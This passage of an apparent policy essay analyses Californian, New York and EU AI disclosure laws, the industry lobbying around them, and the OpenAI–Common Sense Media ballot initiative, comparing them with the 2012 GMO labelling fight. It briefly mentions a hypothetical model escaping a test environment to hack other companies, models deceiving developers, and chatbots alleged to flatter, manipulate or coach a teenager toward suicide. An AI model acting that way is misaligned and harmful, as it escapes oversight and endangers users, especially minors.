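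The definition of a critical incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, like the one Engagious described to its groups, might not qualify if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act also has two tiers, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains. New York requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours, and supervises companies more closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's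 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Labels, notices and training data

SB 942 covers images, video and sound, but not text. Since SB 1000 amended it on 30 September 2026, it has applied to anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Where technically feasible, the system must embed the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in its output. The provider must also give users a free way to read these data and, Morrison Foerster notes, may now rely on another company's tool to do so.

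From January 2027, the 2025 amendments to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) will also require online platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to show their users the embedded data. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state must embed data about their own recordings by default.

SB 1000 removed the part of the act that most resembled a food label, the 2024 requirement that providers offer users a visible mark for AI-generated content. The act's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels lead people to trust anything without one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The federal food label has the same weakness for now, because a shopper may assume that an unlabelled soft drink contains no sugar from engineered beets.

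AB 2013 lists twelve items for a training-data summary, including who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether the developer used artificially generated data. The act applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). Conventus Law points out that the act requires "high-level" information without defining the term, and has no enforcement mechanism. California's general law on unfair competition may provide one, since it covers any unlawful business practice and allows suits by the Attorney General and by people who lost money because of the violation.

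SB 243 covers *companion chatbots*, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is not. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) shows that operators must also publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis of SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors from 2027.

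New York's advertising law requires a conspicuous notice when an advertisement uses a synthetic performer, meaning a realistic digital figure that viewers would not recognise as any actual person. It exempts audio-only advertisements, the use of AI to translate a real performer's words, and advertisements for films or games that use the same synthetic performers.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these duties. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this, though an evidently artistic or satirical work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

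The European and Californian rules on marking AI-generated content developed together. In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who led work on the EU's code of practice for marking said that the Californian act had helped them define and negotiate the code. The start date in the press release is a day earlier than the one in the statute.

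### The attacks of 2012, applied to AI rules

An opposing campaign could find contrasts in these laws as awkward as the one between soy milk and cow's milk in Proposition 37. SB 243 may require a notice on a companion app, but not on a customer-service chatbot or a simple talking speaker. SB 942 requires embedded data in an AI-generated picture but not in an AI-written news story. New York's advertising law requires a notice for a synthetic actor on television but not for a synthetic voice on the radio.

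The original SB 942 would have been easier to mock because it exempted services that offered only their own films, television or games, which a campaign could have called a favour to Hollywood. SB 1000 narrowed this exemption to video games. It also made sharpening a photograph, cropping it or changing its brightness a minor modification that needs no disclosure. Systems designed mainly to help disabled people are exempt until 2029, and few campaigns would want to attack that exemption.

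AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or flying aircraft, and systems built for defence and supplied only to federal bodies. SB 53 does not require the framework from smaller companies, which partly answers the Chamber of Commerce's warning that SB 1047 would fine small startups. The reasons for these exemptions are obvious, whereas Proposition 37's supporters struggled to justify its exemption for alcohol.

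None of the seven rules imposes a cost as visible as the $400 a year that voters heard about in 2012. SB 942 bars providers from charging for the tool that reads the data. A training-data summary is a web page, and a chatbot notice is a sentence on a screen. Companies could pass on their legal costs, but opponents would have trouble turning those costs into a credible yearly figure per household.

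Privacy might be a better subject for a No campaign. From 2028, new phones will by default record their maker, model and version, and the time, in every photograph. Becker's release promises information about "when, where, and how" content originated, although the act does not include location in its list for cameras. An advertisement could use the word "where" to raise fears about location, much as carmakers in Massachusetts used a woman in a dark parking garage to warn about car data. Supporters could reply that SB 1000 bars the checking tool from revealing personal information without the person's consent, but they would have to explain this technical safeguard to people who had just seen a frightening advertisement.

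SB 243 is the only one of the seven that directly lets private individuals sue for damages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this clause has drawn attention because the claims could be large. If 10,000 people each proved an injury from one violation, the minimum damages would be $10 million. But plaintiffs must show that the violation harmed them, which Proposition 37 did not require, so a lawyer would find it harder to assemble a case.

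California's legislature has mostly avoided authorizing private suits since then. Of the AI and privacy bills it passed in 2026, only SB 1119 created a new right for individuals to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In the same session, it abolished private suits under part of an older privacy law. Legislators have therefore learned to leave out the clause that newspapers criticized most consistently in 2012, or have at least found it easier to pass bills without it.

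SB 53 does best on all of these tests. Its exemptions are defensible, its direct costs fall on a handful of companies, and only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties. Employees who report a danger can sue over retaliation, but these whistleblower suits would be hard to present as harassment of small business.

### How companies changed the texts

Industry has put more effort into narrowing AI disclosure rules than into defeating them. SB 53 began as a replacement for SB 1047, a broader bill that would have made developers take safety precautions and let the Attorney General sue over serious harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

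Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and their June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower" than its predecessor and its approach "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill further and that the law gave up provisions on safety and liability.

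New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that took much of its wording from SB 53 but kept some of New York's provisions.

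The compromise relied on a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), her stated reason was that the first text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies as well as the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. These accounts may both be right, since companies had an interest in pointing out vague clauses.

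The bargaining over SB 1000 was less hostile. The committee's analysis of June 2026 recorded no opposition, and the Senate had already passed the bill by 33 votes to 1. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, offered its support if legislators amended the text. Providers gained the right to use another company's tool, were freed from the duty to offer visible marks, and won a clause under which they need not monitor their licensees. The bill also extended the act to smaller providers, some of which may not have had lobbyists in Sacramento.

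Companies that can get a clause changed in committee have less reason to pay for a campaign against the whole law. Food companies could not get Proposition 37 changed this way.

Lobbying has not always worked. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Newsom signed it. On the same day he approved a rule requiring employers to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Labour unions campaigned for these laws, and their members had a more direct interest in them than shoppers had in a food label.

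### A divided industry

The food and seed companies that would have had to change their labels were almost united against Proposition 37, whereas AI companies have disagreed about the rules that would bind them. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, reports that Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, although it would have preferred a consistent federal approach. OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, two California laws from September 2026 on independent auditors of AI companies, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Xinhua reports that the alliance feared California would create separate standards while national and international ones were still developing.

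The organic businesses that paid for the Proposition 37 campaign would not have had to label their own food, but SB 53 applies to Anthropic because it trains frontier models. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore better evidence that the rule is tolerable than an organic grocer's support for Proposition 37 was in 2012.

Anthropic's position may also suit it commercially. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. A legal duty adds little cost for a company that already does this work, and it forces less careful competitors to do the same. The division may not last if a future rule would be expensive for every developer.

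The same split appears in election spending. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, and the first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

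These committees can make legislators afraid to sponsor a disclosure rule, but they cannot defeat a written rule in a public vote, as No on 37 did. An attack ad against a candidate may not mention AI, so legislators can learn little from the election result about what voters think of disclosure. The money also comes from both sides of the industry.

### Lawsuits over compelled speech

Companies that lose in a legislature can still argue in court that a disclosure rule forces them to speak. The Vermont food case depended on whether a label stated a plain, uncontroversial fact, and AI rules vary widely on this point.

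AB 2013 has faced the most direct challenge. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the act compelled its speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the act while the case continued. Most of the disclosures the act requires are factual, such as the dates of collection and whether the developer bought the data, which helps the state. The act's weak point is that it lacks protection for trade secrets, as Conventus Law noted. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so a similar complaint against it would be harder to make.

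SB 53 may be more vulnerable on the speech argument itself. In 2024, after X, also owned by Musk, sued, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed content such as hate speech and extremism. Because the reports required companies to reveal opinions on contested subjects, the court held that they were not commercial speech and applied a much stricter test than *Zauderer*. A company's assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe is also partly an opinion. California could answer that SB 53 requires developers to describe their own procedures and lets them choose the content. Companies that already publish such documents also have little reason to sue.

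A visible label can fail in court because of its size. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI-altered election material but allowed parody if it carried a label. The maker of a Kamala Harris parody video that Musk had shared challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it that October, noting that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen. Embedded data avoid this problem because they put no words on the picture, but this also makes them less useful to ordinary viewers. The laws on synthetic performers require a visible notice, so their defenders may have to show that it leaves room for the advertisement.

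### Federal preemption

The largest threat to the state laws has come from the federal government. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and leading Republicans sought a pause on state AI laws in 2025. That May, the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to its budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later in the year.

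President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or use a power that Congress had already given them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

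In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. State and federal policy were still moving in opposite directions that autumn. On 30 September, while Newsom was signing the last of California's AI bills, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that relied on industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

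Preemption has been harder to obtain for AI than it was for food. Food manufacturers wanted a national law partly because keeping separate stock for one state would be expensive, but an AI developer can publish one safety framework on its website for every state. New York also copied much of California's text, so a company that complies with SB 53 has done most of the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act. Andrews quotes Hochul calling the two laws a "unified benchmark", which weakens the complaint that companies would face fifty different sets of rules.

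SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it. It overrides rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, much as its critics want Congress to override state rules.

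Some of the companies that accepted state rules have also asked for federal ones. When Newsom signed the auditing laws, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Such a law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or a maximum that overrides stricter state laws, as the food act overrode Vermont's.

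## AI questions put to voters

California's AI disclosure rules all came from its legislature, but in late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, each proposed a ballot initiative to regulate chatbots. They merged their initiatives in January 2026 and dropped the merged version a month later. In September, Newsom signed a bill on the same subject that OpenAI supported.

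### A veto and two rival initiatives

The dispute began with AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. OpenAI and industry groups lobbied against it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

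Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its goal but feared that it would unintentionally keep minors from using AI at all, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by Magzter. Instead of that restriction, he signed SB 243, which relies mainly on disclosure through notices and published safety protocols.

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media blamed the technology lobby for the veto of AB 1064 and hoped to get a stronger bill through the legislature in 2026. It also filed an initiative on 22 October, about a week after the veto. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the initiative copied much of AB 1064 and went further. It would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, banned the riskiest, and required independent audits and labels showing the level of risk.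 Children who suffered actual harm could have sued for $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million each, or for three times their actual damages if that was more.

A No campaign would have had many provisions to attack. The initiative also dealt with smartphones in schools, and its definition of a companion chatbot depended partly on whether the program asked "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". Its damages were far larger than those in Proposition 37, although Proposition 37 did not require a plaintiff to show harm.

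OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. It would have required chatbots to tell users under 18 that they were AI. Developers would have needed a protocol to stop chatbots promoting suicide or self-harm, and would have had to report on it to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. CalMatters pointed out that SB 243 already required most of this. Each initiative provided that if voters passed both, only the one with more Yes votes would take effect. OpenAI's initiative could therefore have blocked the stricter one even if most voters had approved both, and critics called the filing manipulative.

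Food companies spent $45 million in 2012 to defeat a disclosure rule, whereas OpenAI proposed one because the alternative was a set of bans enforceable through private lawsuits.

Neither sponsor could be sure how the public would vote. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, told KQED that its polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties. But when Klaus and colleagues surveyed Californian voters in the summer of 2025, 46 percent were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. The support Steyer described resembles Proposition 37's early lead, while the near-even split in the survey suggests that many voters had not formed a firm view.

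### What the merger dropped

OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on 9 January 2026. The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is dated 8 January. The sponsors were almost out of time to make changes, since an initiative's text becomes final about 35 days after filing. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the measure's author, but the text amends initiative 25-0036, which was apparently OpenAI's December filing, judging by the order of the numbers.

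The merged measure would have made companies estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, assess risks to children every year and pay for independent audits. It would have banned advertising that targeted children by tracking them across other services. Its disclosure mandates would have required companies to publish a child safety policy and remind children periodically that they were talking to AI. The full audit reports would have stayed confidential and the public would have seen only summaries, much as SB 53 handles incident reports.

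Common Sense Media gave up the ban on smartphones in schools and the rule against minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk, according to CalMatters. It also dropped the four risk levels and their labels. The largest concession was the private right of action, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false reports. The text also barred anyone from suing over a breach of those duties under the state's unfair competition law.

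Under the merged measure, people could still have sued over violations of SB 243's original requirements, and a child or parent could have claimed damages for actual harm under other state laws. However, the text expressly protected only individual claims of this kind, not class actions.

Dropping the private right of action protected OpenAI from lawsuits, but it would also have helped the measure with voters, because lawsuits were the most common complaint in the 2012 editorials against Proposition 37.

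### A statute, not a constitutional amendment

The filed text of the merged measure amends a chapter of the Business and Professions Code, and Ballotpedia lists the measure as a statute needing 546,651 signatures. CalMatters and KQED both wrongly reported that it would change the state constitution, and CalMatters gave the signature requirement as 874,641, the figure for a constitutional amendment.

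Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected that putting the rules in the constitution would make them too hard to revise. The measure would not have put them there, but his concern was partly right. Its terms allowed the legislature to amend it only by a two-thirds vote of each house, with the governor's signature, and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

### How the sponsors abandoned it

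OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to a report carried by MEXC, and the sponsors expected to start gathering signatures in February. That month, two groups that had sponsored California technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure.

On 12 February, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode AI, an AI policy group, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with the "ill-conceived" initiative. *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an online encyclopedia article, says that Common Sense Media had met groups opposed to the measure, and that the sponsors put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature instead. This fits what Steyer had told reporters in January, that in an ideal world legislators would quickly pass a similar law and "save us a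 lot of money".

But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the initiative. In mid-March more than two dozen organisations, including Encode AI and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked it to do so and to close its campaign committee. In Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*, Adam Billen of Encode AI said that OpenAI had $10 million in the committee and was using the initiative as a threat, since a successful measure would override whatever the legislature passed. The deadline to qualify for the November ballot was 25 June, and the measure did not appear on the ballot.

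### SB 1119

The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him.

The act requires chatbot companies to determine users' ages, give parents controls, undergo independent audits and provide crisis support. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, the company must alert the parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies can also be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including sexual material, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends.

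| | Common Sense Media's initiative | Merged initiative | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Bans on harmful chatbots and products for children | Age estimates, safeguards and parental controls | Age checks, safeguards, parental controls and crisis alerts |
| Independent audits | Yes, with labels showing the level of risk | Yes, with confidential reports | Yes |
| Who could sue over the new duties | Children who suffered actual harm, and the state | Attorney General only | Families in some circumstances, and the state |
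| Outcome | Replaced in January 2026 | Abandoned in February 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |

The bill therefore restored some of the private suits that the merger had removed, though companies influenced the details. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), citing *Politico*, reports that three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendment.

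Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations, and that Anthropic won an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. In August 2026 OpenAI urged Newsom to sign the bill, SB 1119, though a year earlier it had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and burden companies. It said SB 1119 built on measures it had backed, including the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

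### Why an initiative can produce a bill

Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative even after gathering signatures, provided it has not yet qualified for the ballot. Before that point, the sponsor, the industry and the legislature may all prefer a bill to a vote.

Suppose an initiative would cost an industry $300 million if it passed, has an even chance of passing, and would cost $50 million to oppose. Going to a vote then costs the industry $200 million on average, $150 million from the initiative and $50 million for the campaign. It does better to accept any bill that costs less than that. The sponsor may also prefer a weaker but certain law, with no campaign to pay for, to an even chance of the full initiative. Legislators get a law they can amend by an ordinary vote.

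These sums are invented, but an even chance is realistic, since little more than half of the measures in Jarvis's sample that led early passed. The defeat of Proposition 37 suggests that opponents can improve their odds by spending. If the industry believed that its $50 million would cut the initiative's chance to one in five, a vote would cost it only $110 million on average, and the sponsor would have to settle for a weaker bill. A sponsor without money for a campaign therefore has little to bargain with. Common Sense Media had announced an initial $1 million, less than supporters of Proposition 37 paid for signatures alone.

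In the best-known bargain of this kind, Alastair Mactaggart withdrew his initiative in return for California's consumer privacy law of 2018. Both houses passed the law unanimously on 28 June, his deadline for withdrawing, and the governor signed it that day. Technology companies disliked the law but preferred it to an initiative, partly because the legislature could amend it before it took effect in 2020. The law also gave consumers a much narrower right to sue, mainly over data breaches, than the initiative would have. Mactaggart later decided that the law needed protection from industry lobbying and returned with Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020 with about 56 percent of the vote.

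In the chatbot case, bargaining again narrowed the private right to sue. But Mactaggart had a measure ready for the ballot, while the chatbot sponsors stopped pursuing theirs in February. No new initiative could reach the November ballot after 25 June, so the threat of a vote that year can't explain why the legislature passed SB 1119 two months later. The initiative probably mattered more at the start, because it led OpenAI to publicly support age checks, audits and parental controls. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and a new bill from AB 1064's author also gave companies reasons to negotiate.

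Bargaining over initiatives is now routine in California. LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026) described Democrats making deals with interest groups in June 2026 to keep controversial measures off the ballot. They failed to reach one on the billionaire tax, which went to voters and lost. A withdrawn initiative isn't proof of a deal. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that Alexander Oldham proposed a state commission with power to limit the expansion of AI systems, then withdrew the initiative three weeks after it was cleared for signature gathering. No similar bill had passed when he withdrew it.

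### Whether a company can lock in weak rules

Opponents of the merged measure argued that a company could use the same process to protect itself from stricter laws. John Bennett of CITED made this argument in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, saying that legislators could not simply return "in a year or two" to deal with new dangers because any change would need a two-thirds vote. He also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the other groups that had worked for stronger laws.

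The text gave this argument some support. Companies had to assess risks of "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Depression or emotional dependence would not have counted by itself, though other clauses dealt with manipulation. The measure's stated purposes also included support for "economic progress", so a company could have argued in court that a stricter amendment did not further that purpose.

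The measure did not require companies to decrypt encrypted conversations, and Billen read this as an attempt to keep dead children's chat logs out of court. This objection is weaker, because the clause applied only to duties under that chapter of the law. It is hard to see how it could have blocked evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

Critics also distrusted the sponsor, OpenAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) wrote that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and argued that a company with that record should not write the rules.

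Common Sense Media answered that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not directly address the letter's objections. A better reply is that the two-thirds rule was looser than California's default, which requires another public vote for any amendment. Proposition 37 had a clause similar to the two-thirds rule. Limits on amendment can also protect strong rules from later lobbying. Mactaggart's Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority, but only to further its purpose. The objection is therefore mainly to the content of OpenAI's rules, and to locking in any rule for such a fast-changing technology.

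Companies can win through ballot measures. Proposition 22, which companies such as Uber and Lyft paid to pass in 2020, exempted them from a law on employment benefits and required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature to amend. OpenAI's proposed measure would have set a much lower threshold for amendments and added duties instead of removing them. The legislature remained free to pass broader rules and did so.

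### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have decided some AI questions directly, but these were local measures about data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting them in 40 of 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They passed 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

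Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, including four in the town of Wilmington, so the contests were not fully independent. Nine of the 41 were non-binding statements of opinion. A tendency to vote No to keep things as they are can't explain the results, because 27 of the measures won with a Yes vote. But a ban on data centres keeps a town physically as it is, so a cautious voter might have seen Yes as the safer choice.

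Bonatesta's account does not include campaign spending, so readers can't tell whether developers advertised heavily and lost or hardly campaigned at all. Proposition 37 also had high early support, and without spending figures the 40 results are no evidence that voters would resist a large No campaign.

The data centre votes are also weak evidence about disclosure rules because they concerned a more tangible issue. Residents can picture a data centre at the edge of town, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Labelling an AI-generated video does not affect anyone's electricity bill. Almost all the binding measures restricted or permitted construction, while a disclosure mandate leaves a company free to build. Votes on genetically engineered food differed in a similar way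 in 2014, when Jackson County in Oregon banned engineered crops by a wide margin and the state as a whole narrowly rejected mandatory labels.

The votes are somewhat better evidence of how far voters believe the AI industry's promises. Seven of the defeated measures were non-binding expressions of support, so a Yes vote would not have approved any construction. Voters may simply have disliked large industrial buildings, but the promised benefits evidently did not persuade them.

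OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence that AI companies lack credibility with voters. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense Media appealed as a partner because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted it. After the sponsors paused the initiative, a group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition sought endorsements for child safety legislation. OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, but the coalition did not disclose this when it appealed to other groups. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quoted the leader of one nonprofit involved, who said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling".

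The Grocery Manufacturers Association hid its members' names in Washington in 2013 for much the same reason, and the labelling measure there still lost. Distrust probably hurts a company more when it asks voters to approve rules it proposes than when it pays for a No campaign. Monsanto was the largest donor against Proposition 37, but voters did not have to trust the company to worry about lawsuits or grocery bills.
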